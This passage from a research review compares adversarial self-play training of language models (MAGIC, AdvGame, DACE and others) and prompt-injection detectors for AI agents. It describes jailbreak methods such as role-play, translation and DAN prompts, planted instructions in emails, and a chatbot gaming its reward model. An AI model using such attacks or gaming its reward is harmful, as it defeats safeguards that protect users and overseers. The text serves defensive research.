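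| Attack success, HarmBench | 36.3 | 23.7 | 5.5 | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 |
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 70.1 | 44.2 | 19.8 | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 |
| Attack success, DAN | 32.7 | 32.3 | 4.3 | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 |
| Attack success, WildGuardTest | 36.5 | 25.5 | 2.3 | 38.6 | 22.0 | 1.2 |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 99.2 | 98.0 | 96.8 | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 94.0 | 90.4 | 94.5 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 81.2 |
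| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.7 | 34.3 | 33.2 | 29.9 | 28.6 | 27.6 |

The attack tests use fixed sets of disguised requests. The harmless requests resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo. MAGIC and AdvGame both made Qwen much more robust but slightly less helpful, while Self-RedTeam improved robustness less, and hardly at all on DAN. The evaluations used different judges, so a gap of a few points between MAGIC and AdvGame is weak evidence that either is better.

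Llama 3.1 8B benefited less evenly. With AdvGame, the attack success rate on HarmBench fell from 25.0% to 7.4%, but the share of harmless WildJailbreak requests that the model answered also fell, from 98.8% to 69.9%. Paulus and colleagues describe the overall loss of compliance as slight, which doesn't fit that result. With MAGIC, the attack success rate on HarmBench fell from 21.3% to 1.7%, and the model still answered 96.8% of the harmless requests. According to its developers' figures, quoted by Wen and colleagues, Self-RedTeam lowered the attack success rate on HarmBench from 21.3% to 14.4% and the AlpacaEval score from 24.2% to 21.4%. When Paulus and colleagues trained Llama with Self-RedTeam themselves, the AlpacaEval score fell much further, from 29.9% to 13.1%, so their version may be a poor reproduction.

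Li and Song tested Vicuna, Llama 3 and Mistral models against three attack programs. GCG adds a string of characters that it finds with the model's gradient, while PAIR and TAP use a language model to rewrite a request repeatedly. The MACE defence lowered the average attack success rate from 65.1% to 8.8%, compared with 11.9% for the best other defence. The success rate is the average of the share of answers that lack standard refusal phrases and the share that GPT-4o classified as harmful. A polite, harmless deflection can therefore count as half a success for the attacker. MACE's own attacker still succeeded 17.5% of the time against the final defender. On the three models tested for side effects, refusals of harmless requests rose by about two percentage points and helpfulness fell by 0.1 to 0.2 on a ten-point scale.

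### How much a trained attacker adds

These comparisons test whole systems, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from letting the attacker learn. Experiments that stop the attacker from learning and change nothing else can measure that.

In AdvGame, training the defender against an attacker that had learned only the correct output format worked nearly as well on HarmBench, where the attack success rate rose from 4.7% to 5.1%. The rate rose more on WildJailbreak (8.5% to 16.6%) and DAN (10.3% to 15.0%). The choice of model versions used to generate training texts mattered more. AdvGame normally uses a moving average of recent versions of each model, which makes training more stable. When Paulus and colleagues used only the newest version, the rate on WildJailbreak rose to 49.5%.

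In MAGIC, the main benefit of an attacker that keeps learning seems to be fewer unnecessary refusals. A defender trained on plain harmful requests, without an attacker, had a lower attack success rate on WildJailbreak than the full system (12.7%, against 19.8%), but answered only 49.6% of the harmless requests that resembled attacks. A defender trained against an attacker that stopped learning after its preparation also had a 12.7% attack success rate. It answered 91.6% of those harmless requests, but scored only 23.5% on AlpacaEval, compared with 33.2% for the full system.

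Li and Song report a larger effect on robustness. Freezing MACE's attacker raised the attack success rate by 12.8%, and replacing its search with random rewriting raised it by 20.7% (both probably percentage points). The experiments differ in how capable the attacker was when it was frozen, which may explain some of the disagreement.

### One model or two, zero-sum or not

Paulus and colleagues argue that one model shouldn't be both attacker and defender, because a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is itself unsafe to release. They also worry that the roles interfere with each other, for example when the attacker learns to refuse. Wen and colleagues similarly expect the opposing goals to pull the same parameters in different directions. On the other hand, a single model needs less memory, and learning to disguise attacks may help it recognise them. Self-play of this kind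 has worked well in chess and Go, as Paulus and colleagues acknowledge, but in those games a program that can play both sides isn't a safety risk.

The weaker results of Self-RedTeam are not good evidence against sharing parameters, because the newer systems changed several things at once. One version of AdvGame is close to Self-RedTeam but has separate models and rewards that aren't zero-sum:

| Attack success, Qwen2.5-7B | Self-RedTeam | Separate models, new rewards | Full AdvGame |
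|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 16.8% | 14.9% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 41.1% | 22.3% | 8.5% |
| DAN | 36.3% | 31.7% | 10.3% |

The two disputed changes together account for less than a fifth of the improvement on HarmBench and DAN, but more than half on WildJailbreak. Even there, other differences in training may have contributed, and these figures don't show which of the two changes mattered.

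The objection to zero-sum rewards is that the attacker can win too easily, by getting the defender to write gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good deflection. AdvGame therefore rewards the attacker only for particular errors, as Ehrenberg and colleagues' strategic training does. MAGIC's rewards have the problem that Paulus and colleagues describe, at least for harmful seeds, where gibberish would presumably count as a harmless answer without a refusal and raise the attacker's reward from −2 to 0. MAGIC's defender still became much more robust, so the problem doesn't always make training fail. The usual argument for zero-sum rewards is that they protect the defender against attackers with unexpected aims, because they reward the attacker in training for any failure the judge can detect.

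This dispute matters because training is limited in practice, and the attacker's rewards determine which requests the defender practises on. If training reached an exact equilibrium, the dispute would hardly matter, because, as Paulus and colleagues note, the defender's best answer to a request doesn't depend on the attacker's strategy.

### What MAGIC's equilibrium guarantees

In a Nash equilibrium, the defender's answers to requests the attacker never sends only have to be good enough that the attacker would gain nothing by sending those requests. A subgame-perfect equilibrium requires the defender to give the best possible answer to every request, whether or not the attacker sends it, and the attacker to choose the best request given those answers.

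Wen and colleagues call an answer safe if the defender's reward for it is at least zero. They prove that at a subgame-perfect equilibrium every answer the defender might give is safe, provided that each request has at least one safe answer, such as a refusal. The best answer to a request earns at least as much as any safe one, so it earns at least zero. If the defender sometimes gave an unsafe answer, it could raise its average reward by giving the best one instead, so it would not be playing optimally. The result applies to an actual chatbot only if training has reached the equilibrium.

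The proof doesn't use the attacker's choice, so the guarantee rests entirely on the assumption that the defender is optimal. Wen and colleagues consider their result stronger than Self-RedTeam's, which guarantees only that the average reward for each request is at least zero. But for harmful requests, it is no stronger if the game is zero-sum and a refusal always earns the highest reward. In that case, if the defender occasionally failed on a request the attacker wasn't sending, the attacker would gain by sending it, so a Nash equilibrium would also rule out such failures.

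The assumption that a safe answer always exists is plausible for most harmful requests, but it makes the guarantee weaker than it sounds. With the rewards in the table, refusing a harmless request earns zero, which counts as safe, so a chatbot that refused everything would meet the guarantee. It wouldn't be at the equilibrium, because helpful answers earn more. A refusal can also do harm, for example to somebody who asks what to do after swallowing poison. And as in the hidden-intent games, two people with different aims may send the same words, and then no answer suits both.

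The assumption of an optimal answer to every request is much harder to satisfy. Wen and colleagues say that computing the exact equilibrium is generally intractable for language models. Their training covers only requests that the current attacker writes, so it puts no direct pressure on answers to any others. It also penalises the defender for moving away from the original model. Paulus and colleagues give the optimal defender under such a penalty:

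$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

With β at 0.1, an answer whose reward *R* is 1 lower than another's becomes about 22,000 times less likely relative to that answer, but its probability never reaches zero. MAGIC's theorem leaves out this penalty.

Attacks from outside the training loop confirm that MAGIC's trained defender, a version of Qwen, was far from optimal. With GPT-4o as the judge, training reduced the success rate of PAIR from 44.4% to 25.3%, of TAP from 63.8% to 35.6%, and of AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds up a library of strategies, from 75.0% to 54.7%. In a test with multi-turn conversations, at least one of ten strategies succeeded for 85.4% of harmful requests, compared with 94.9% before training.

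There is also little reason to assume that this kind of training converges. Dalvi and colleagues' spam game kept cycling. Wen and colleagues report that the contest between their two models gradually stabilised, but they don't prove that the training converges, and a contest can also stabilise because the attacker has stopped finding anything new.

### Attacker collapse and defender forgetting

Yu and colleagues found that MAGIC's attacker eventually became worse than an untrained one. They had each attacker rewrite 600 harmful requests and averaged its success over four models that had played no part in the training:

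| Attacker | Success against four other models | Success against MAGIC's defender |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.5% | 10.5% |
| MAGIC, step 150 | 43.9% | 7.7% |
| MAGIC, step 300 | 14.3% | 3.8% |
| DACE, step 300 | 67.7% | 16.3% |

Testing MAGIC's defender only against the attacker it trained with gives an attack success rate of 3.8%, which makes the defender look safer than it is.

Yu and colleagues describe two ways such training can go wrong. One is attacker collapse, in which the attacker settles on a few strategies that have brought high rewards. They sort attacks into 120 cells, one for each combination of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles of rewriting, and calculate the entropy, which measures how evenly the attacks are spread across the cells. They count the attacker as collapsed if the entropy is below a chosen share of its maximum.

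Defender forgetting means that old attacks start to work again. The formula averages the change in success rate when attacks that fooled an earlier version of the defender are replayed against the current version. If the average success rate rises by more than a set tolerance, the defender has forgotten. The formula can miss some forgetting. An attack might succeed 80% of the time at first, 5% after the defender learns to resist it, and 80% again later, but comparing the first and last versions would show no change.

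DACE changes MAGIC's training in two ways. Against collapse, it pays the attacker a bonus for attacks in cells it has rarely used:

$$R_{\text{div}}=\max\left(0,\ \frac{\text{rise in entropy from this attack}}{\text{largest rise any cell could give}}\right)$$

An attack earns the full bonus in the emptiest cell and may earn none in a crowded one. Failed attacks earn half the bonus, so the attacker still has some reason to explore.

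DACE stores successful attacks and mixes some of them into the defender's later training to reduce forgetting. For each stored attack, it counts successes *s* and failures *f* and estimates the chance that the attack still works as (1 + *s*)/(2 + *s* + *f*). A new attack starts with one success and an estimate of 2/3. One refusal lowers this to 1/2, and a second lowers it to 2/5, low enough that the program discards the attack. The counts also shrink by 10% each round, so older results count for less. When choosing attacks to replay, the program favours those with high estimates but also tries some whose estimates are uncertain.

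The two changes have separate effects. Without the bonus, the attacker's coverage fell to 34.7% of the cells, but the defender still resisted old attacks about as well as in the full system. Without the stored attacks, coverage stayed at 99.1%, but early attacks succeeded 3.4 times as often as against the full system.

The evidence that MAGIC's attacker had collapsed is less clear. In the last 15 training steps, MAGIC's attacker used 46% of the cells and DACE's used 88%, but their entropies were 3.38 and 3.46, or 71% and 72% of the maximum. These values correspond to an even spread over about 29 and 32 cells. DACE's attacker apparently used most of its extra cells only rarely, so the two attackers were almost equally varied by Yu and colleagues' definition. MAGIC's attacker clearly became weaker, but a loss of variety may not be the main reason.

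DACE's defender did better than MAGIC's against unfamiliar attacks. On Qwen2.5-7B, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 42.8% of the time against DACE's defender and 54.7% against MAGIC's, while PAIR succeeded 17.8% and 25.3% of the time. The average improvement over six tests was 4.3 percentage points on Qwen and 11.3 on Llama. Attacks in multi-turn conversations still succeeded 79.1% of the time, compared with 85.4% for MAGIC. Yu and colleagues copied MAGIC's results from the earlier paper and prepared their attacker with different data, so DACE's two changes may not account for all of the difference.

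In *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution*, Raj and Deb (2026) suggest training many attackers and many defenders, and scoring each attacker against all the defenders. An attack that exploits the quirks of one defender would then score poorly. They borrow the method from military simulations and haven't tested it on language models. It could take a lot of computation, since 20 attackers and 20 defenders make 400 pairs to test in every round.

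### What learned attackers explain about people

Learned attackers use many of the same strategies as people, including role-play, false academic purposes, emotional appeals and translation. But researchers had taught the models these strategies, so the overlap is only weak evidence that people choose them because they are the best available. MAGIC's attacker practised 20 existing strategies before the game began, and Li and Song compiled MACE's categories from real tactics and earlier lists of jailbreaks. In training, the attackers mostly learned how to choose and combine strategies. For example, Wen and colleagues report that their attacker learned to combine role-play with translation.

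The learned attackers' incentives also differ from a person's. They aren't penalized for extra attempts, never lose an account, and don't need to use the answer. MAGIC and AdvGame reward their attackers when the defender refuses a harmless request. Very few people would want that, but the reward helps to keep the defender useful.

We know a learned attacker's objective exactly, as we almost never do with a person, but its attacks still may not be the best ones for that objective. By the end of training, MAGIC's attacker did worse against its own defender than an untrained model did. Anyone who inferred the attacker's aims by assuming that it chose well could easily get them wrong.

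Training against a learned attacker can still help against prompts written by people. MAGIC and AdvGame both made DAN, a set of jailbreak prompts that people had shared online, far less successful on Qwen. On Llama, MAGIC lowered the prompts' success rate from 51.7% to 5.0%, but AdvGame lowered it only from 49.3% to 42.0%. AdvGame did much better on the same Llama model against WildJailbreak's disguised requests, cutting their success rate from 58.6% to 6.4%. The DAN prompts are old and were written for other chatbots, so they don't show what someone would try after the newly trained model refused them.

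## When a model of the attacker helps a defence and when it misleads

The case for building a defence around a model of the attacker depends on four premises: attackers have stable aims and costs, the defender can learn what these are, a system trained against the modelled attacker also resists the real one, and real attackers' response to the new defence doesn't undo the gain. Most of the recent experiments concern the last two.

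### Attackers have stable aims and costs

Some constraints on attackers hardly change. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* that anyone disguising a harmful post has to keep its meaning. Changing "I want to kill you" to "I want to play basketball" would get the post past a filter, but the new message wouldn't threaten anyone. Attackers also have no reason to disguise a post that already gets through, as in Dalvi and colleagues' model.

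Costs change much faster. Dalvi and colleagues assigned disguises a cost per word or character, which made sense when a person had to write them. Chai and colleagues used one attack program that has a language model rephrase the text, so a complete rewrite may now take little more effort than a respelling. If rewriting the whole message had a cost of only 0.5, the spammer who added "seminar" and "syntax" at a total cost of 2 would do that instead, and a defender expecting the two added words would be looking for the wrong disguise.

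A defender can re-estimate how hard each change is for an attacker whenever the filter is retrained. It also helps to rely as much as possible on the attacker's need to keep the meaning, because no new tool removes that need. But a platform faces many different attackers at once, so the premise has to mean that the mix of attackers stays stable. That mix could shift even if no individual attacker ever changed.

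### The defender can learn them

A defender's record of past attacks is a biased sample, because it contains mostly the ones that failed. Suppose attackers send an email provider equal numbers of respelled and rewritten messages, and the filter catches 90% of the respellings but only 10% of the rewrites. Nine out of ten attacks in the provider's records will be respellings, so the provider may conclude that attackers prefer them. Checking a random sample of delivered mail by hand would correct this, but it takes staff and raises privacy problems.

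Even a complete record of past behaviour may fit several kinds of attacker. Choi and colleagues found that training against the wrong one can still give most of the benefit, but attackers who behave identically against the current filter may respond differently to the new one. A provider can reduce this risk by trying the new filter on part of the mail first and watching how senders respond.

### Training against the modelled attacker protects against the real one

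How well a defence works depends on how closely the real attack resembles the modelled one. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* compares three kinds of model that score texts. A retriever finds passages that match a query in a large collection, a reranker puts those passages in order, and a reward model scores a chatbot's answers while the chatbot is being trained.

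The researchers used two families of attack. In the first, a program edits an irrelevant passage or a bad answer step by step until it outscores the good ones. The edits may be simple changes such as typos and swapped words, replacements chosen with the model's gradient, or words that a language model suggests to fit the context. The program tests 256 versions at each step and stops after at most 512 steps. In the second family, the attacker inserts text. Adding an unrelated sentence to a good text counts as a success if the score rises at all, and adding the query to an irrelevant passage counts if the passage then ranks first.

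The table shows the results for rerankers. The first three numeric columns give the average number of edits an attack needed, counting a failed attack as 512 edits, so higher is better for the defender. The last two give attack success rates.

| Training | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Suggested words | Unrelated sentence | Inserted query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 122 | 61.8 | 87.6 | 21.1% | 3.08% |
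| Simple edits | 270 | 106 | 115 | 23.0% | 3.05% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 202 | 178 | 111 | 21.8% | 2.96% |
| Moved embeddings | 168 | 76.2 | 90.9 | 20.1% | 3.29% |
| Inserted text | 112 | 52.4 | 82.5 | 0.20% | 0.03% |
| All four | 273 | 151 | 116 | 0.32% | 0.03% |

Training on one kind of edit helped against other kinds of edits but barely helped against inserted text. Training on simple edits made unrelated sentences slightly more effective as attacks, and stronger training tended to increase this effect. Training on inserted text almost eliminated attacks of that kind but made the rerankers a little easier to beat by editing.

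Retrievers showed much the same split. Training on inserted text cut the success rate of unrelated sentences from 31.2% to 10.2% but barely changed the number of edits that other attacks needed. In reward models, by contrast, training on inserted text raised the number of simple edits needed from 98 to 163, more than moving the embeddings did. Training on paraphrases gave little protection to any of the three models. A defence that transfers to other attacks in one system may therefore not do so in another.

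Simple edits still beat rerankers trained on all four kinds of change 80.8% of the time, compared with 94.2% without the training. The researchers attribute this to the attacker's large budget and warn that smaller budgets can make a model look more robust than it is. Under the cost model, when a success is worth 200 edits to the attacker, the average attack is worthwhile at 122 edits but not at 273, even though the success rate has fallen only modestly. The combined training also did not harm the rerankers' ordinary performance, which rose from 61.5 to 62.4 on the researchers' scale.

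A defence can also be weak even when it is trained on the right kinds of attack. Sai Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the Attack*, trained a detector of AI-written text on character, word and sentence changes, then tested it on the same kinds. They set it to wrongly flag 1% of human texts. Before adversarial training, it caught 94.3% of unaltered AI texts. Afterwards, it caught 59.3% of AI texts with a mixture of character changes, 53.3% with word changes and 48.8% with sentence changes. They don't report how the detector did on altered texts before adversarial training, so we can't tell how much the training helped.

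Their own method first converts each text to a standard form. It then measures how far the original differs from that form, for example in spelling, word order and meaning, and gives the measurements to the classifier. This version caught 91.2%, 88.7% and 82.6% of the same texts. In training, though, only AI-written texts had been altered, so any sign of alteration identified a text as AI-written. Dalvi and colleagues similarly assumed that honest senders don't disguise their mail. The assumption that only AI-written texts show signs of alteration would fail for a student who makes many typing errors.

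### An attack type left out of training

Chai and colleagues tested their detector on a kind of attack that was absent from its training. They trained it on three programs that change characters, replace words with synonyms, or rephrase sentences. They then tested it on a fourth, which finds the parts of a text that most affect the classifier's output and alters them at several levels.

The detector has a language model rewrite each post several times while keeping its meaning. Five classifiers then score the original and all the rewrites, and the detector takes a weighted average. An attacker may find one wording that a classifier gets wrong, but most other wordings of the same threat should still score as harmful. For a simple average with one classifier, Chai and colleagues give a lower limit on the probability of a correct answer:

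$$P(\text{correct})\ \ge\ 1-\frac{\sigma^2}{(N+1)\,\delta^2}$$

*N* is the number of rewrites, σ is how much the scores vary between wordings, and δ is the distance from the average score to the threshold. If σ is 0.3 and δ is 0.2, nine rewrites guarantee a correct answer at least 77.5% of the time. But the guarantee assumes that the post's wording is typical, and the attacker chose that wording because it is atypical. It also assumes that errors on different rewrites are independent, which is unlikely if the language model keeps some of the attacker's words.

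On a collection of posts about news rumours, the attack success rate was 10.6% for the three familiar programs and 13.2% for the new one. The best of the other defences, which Chai and colleagues had strengthened with similar rewriting and the same five classifiers, let through about 15% of the new program's attacks. The new program was also the most effective against an undefended classifier, succeeding 75.0% of the time, compared with 43.6% to 58.3% for the other three. Its slightly higher success rate against the defence may therefore be due as much to its strength as to its novelty.

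Adversarial training helped about equally against the familiar programs and the new one. Removing it lowered the detector's accuracy under attack by 3.9 and 3.6 points, respectively. But rewriting probably mattered more. In a separate test with a single classifier, rewriting and averaging cut the fourth program's success rate from 75.0% to 31.9%, while ordinary adversarial training cut it only to 63.4%. The most useful assumption about the attacker here seems to be the simplest one, that the attacker has to keep the meaning.

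### The attacker's reply does not undo the gain

Chai and colleagues say they assume an attacker who knows the detector's design. But in the test with the fourth program, they gave every detector the same altered posts, so the attacker could not respond to the finished defence. Sai Teja and colleagues leave to future work an attacker who learns to keep their detector's measurements small. Defences tested only on fixed attacks have often failed against adaptive ones.

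Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, made this comparison for AI agents that read emails and web pages on a user's behalf. An attacker plants an instruction in one of these texts, such as an order to send money, and hopes that the agent obeys it. The fixed attack always uses the same template. In the adaptive attack, a language model rewrites the instruction over six rounds, learning each time whether it worked on the defended agent. These are some of the results for AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks:

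| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 52.5% | 65.8% |
| DataFilter | 12.8% | 33.8% | 64.2% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 26.7% | 44.5% |
| DRIFT | 2.5% | 6.1% | 49.1% |
| CAD | 0.0% | 8.0% | 57.6% |

CAD, Liu and colleagues' own detector, deletes sentences that seem malicious. It examines each sentence on its own and uses embeddings to measure how much the sentence changes the combined meaning of the user's request and the document. PIGuard looked as safe as CAD against the fixed attack, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than three times as often against PIGuard as against CAD.

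A fixed attack can be a harder test than an adaptive one. With no defence, the fixed template worked better than the rewritten instructions. Against another defence, PromptLocate, the template succeeded 43.8% of the time and the rewritten instructions 21.0%. Attackers can use either, so a defender should plan for the higher success rate.

Liu and colleagues then added adversarial training to CAD. A language model wrote up to 21 paraphrases of each planted instruction in advance, without testing them on the detector. The training loss is a weighted average of the loss on these paraphrases and the loss on the original data, and the defender chooses the weight. The table shows the results for each group of tasks under the adaptive attack. The first three groups belong to AgentDojo and the others to AgentDyn, which has longer and more varied tasks.

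| Tasks | Completed: no training | Weight 1% | Weight 5% | Attack succeeds: no training | Weight 1% | Weight 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 56.2% | 50.0% | 56.2% | 5.6% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Slack | 66.7% | 71.4% | 57.1% | 14.3% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Travel | 50.0% | 30.0% | 11.7% | 4.3% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| GitHub | 50.0% | 40.0% | 5.0% | 8.3% | 8.0% | 4.3% |
| Shopping | 20.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
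| Daily life | 40.0% | 33.3% | 5.0% | 14.0% | 10.3% | 0.7% |

With a weight of 5%, the adaptive attack never succeeded on AgentDojo, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 57.6% to 41.7%. Most of that loss was in Travel, though Liu and colleagues call the overall loss of usefulness modest. On AgentDyn, the agent completed only 3.3% of its tasks after the same training. Very light training, with a weight of 0.1%, didn't help there either. Completed tasks fell from 36.7% to 27.8%, while attack success rose from 8.6% to 10.4%. Each group has only about 20 ordinary tasks, so differences of one or two tasks mean little, but the losses in Travel and GitHub are far larger than that.

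Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are and how much harm they do. Let λ be the share of tasks in which somebody has planted an instruction, and *H* the harm from a successful attack, measured in completed tasks. If training lowers attack success by Δ*a* and task completion by Δ*u*, it pays roughly when

$$\lambda\,H\,\Delta a \;>\; (1-\lambda)\,\Delta u$$

If one task in 100 is under attack, training with a weight of 5% is worthwhile in Slack when a successful attack does at least as much harm as losing about 66 completed tasks. In Travel, the threshold is about 880 tasks. A stolen bank password might well be that harmful, but a misleading hotel recommendation probably isn't.

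Liu and colleagues also tried moving the detector's embeddings along the gradient instead of paraphrasing, and found nearly the same trade-off. With a weight of 5%, the agent completed 44.0% of AgentDojo's tasks, and the adaptive attack succeeded 2.1% of the time. So training against an attacker that couldn't exist gave real protection, although a similar method gave rerankers little protection against gradient-guided swaps. The difference may be that this detector works on embeddings of whole sentences, which a paraphrase shifts slightly in many directions at once.

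A chatbot in training acts as an adaptive attacker on its reward model, because it learns to give whatever answers score highly, including ones that don't deserve to. The text-scoring study trained chatbots with ordinary reward models and with ones that had gone through the combined adversarial training. In one comparison, a language model acting as judge preferred the chatbot trained with the more robust reward model 46.3% of the time and the other 42.6% of the time, and the rest were ties. The gain was small, but it held even though the chatbot was optimising against the reward model throughout training.

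### When the attacker knows the design

Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography is that a system should stay secure even if everyone knows how it works. Chai and colleagues apply it to detectors of harmful posts because many designs and much of the code are public, and attackers can often infer or steal the rest.

A cipher can meet this standard because it has a secret key, which its owner can replace if it leaks. Text filters rarely have anything comparable. Lowd and Meek showed that a spammer can get around a filter by sending test messages, even if its parameters are secret. Randomising comes closest to a key. In the game with two word lists, the defender could safely announce the odds of trusting each list as long as every draw stayed hidden.

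The principle is a good reason to assume the worst about the attacker's knowledge, but it doesn't apply to the attacker's aims. A spammer who saw a filter's published word shares would learn how to get an honest message blocked, but would gain no reason to do so. A defender can therefore assume that attackers know everything and still expect them to seek only certain errors, as in strategic training. The informed spam filter instead assumes that the spammer doesn't know everything, because it relies on the spammer believing that the filter is a plain one.

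Assuming that spammers know everything about the filter is also a poor way to predict attacks, because spammers who are unsure of the threshold disguise their messages differently from those who know it. A provider that wants to forecast next month's spam needs a realistic guess about what spammers know, even if it designs the filter to resist spammers who know everything.

### Paying people to attack

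Developers often pay people to attack a system before real attackers do. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), describes how a hypothetical developer could use such tests to argue that an AI assistant is safe enough to release. The developer uses the results to estimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, then puts this estimate into a model of how far the extra effort would discourage misuse.

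This works only if the testers have reason to try as hard as a real attacker would. Suppose evading the safeguards takes 40 hours. A tester who earns $500 for a success and values an hour at $50 should stop after ten hours, so the test will probably find nothing. An attacker who would gain $5,000 and values time the same could carry on for up to 100 hours. From a failed test, the developer learns only that evasion takes somebody with the tester's skills more than ten hours.

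Payment can also steer testers towards the wrong errors. If a developer pays for any answer that isn't a refusal, testers will look for the easiest ones to get, including vague answers that nobody could use. Similarly, when crowd workers attacked a film-review classifier, many of their successful texts no longer expressed the original opinion. A test like that overstates how vulnerable the system is to an attacker who must preserve the meaning.

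Testers are usually allowed to fail as often as they like, while a real attacker may lose an account after a few suspicious requests. But attackers can copy from each other. Even if hardly any of the thousands of people who want the same forbidden answer would spend 40 hours on it, one enthusiast can publish a prompt that works for the rest.

A developer can make the test more realistic by paying only for answers that a specialist judges useful, charging testers for accounts that get banned, and letting them share methods. The reward should reflect the most determined attacker the developer is worried about. For the most harmful kinds of misuse, no developer could offer enough, so a paid tester's failed attack is weak evidence of safety.

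### Choosing what to assume

Modelling the attacker's aims makes most sense when only a few errors could benefit anyone and false alarms are very harmful. Spam meets both conditions, and so do posts that only their authors can edit. But the defender has to be fairly confident about those aims, because a wrong guess can hurt the defence more than a right guess helps it, as in one of Ehrenberg and colleagues' image tests.

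A defender is safer assuming the worst about attackers' aims when a single successful attack could be disastrous, when the defender knows little about who the attackers are, or when the extra protection has almost no drawbacks. In the Banking tasks, adversarial training stopped every adaptive attack in the test without reducing performance on ordinary tasks, so the defender did not need to guess what the attacker wanted.

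Many defenders will do best to assume that the attacker knows how their system is designed and has practised on it, and to use evidence about the attacker's aims to decide which errors matter most. They should train on both inserted text and edits to existing text, since training on one doesn't reliably protect against the other.

Defenders then need to test the finished defence against attackers who don't fit the model. For a spam filter, these might include a spammer who makes one more change than the model allows and another who doesn't disguise the message at all. If the filter does worse against them than one built without the model, the provider has to judge how common such spammers are before relying on it.
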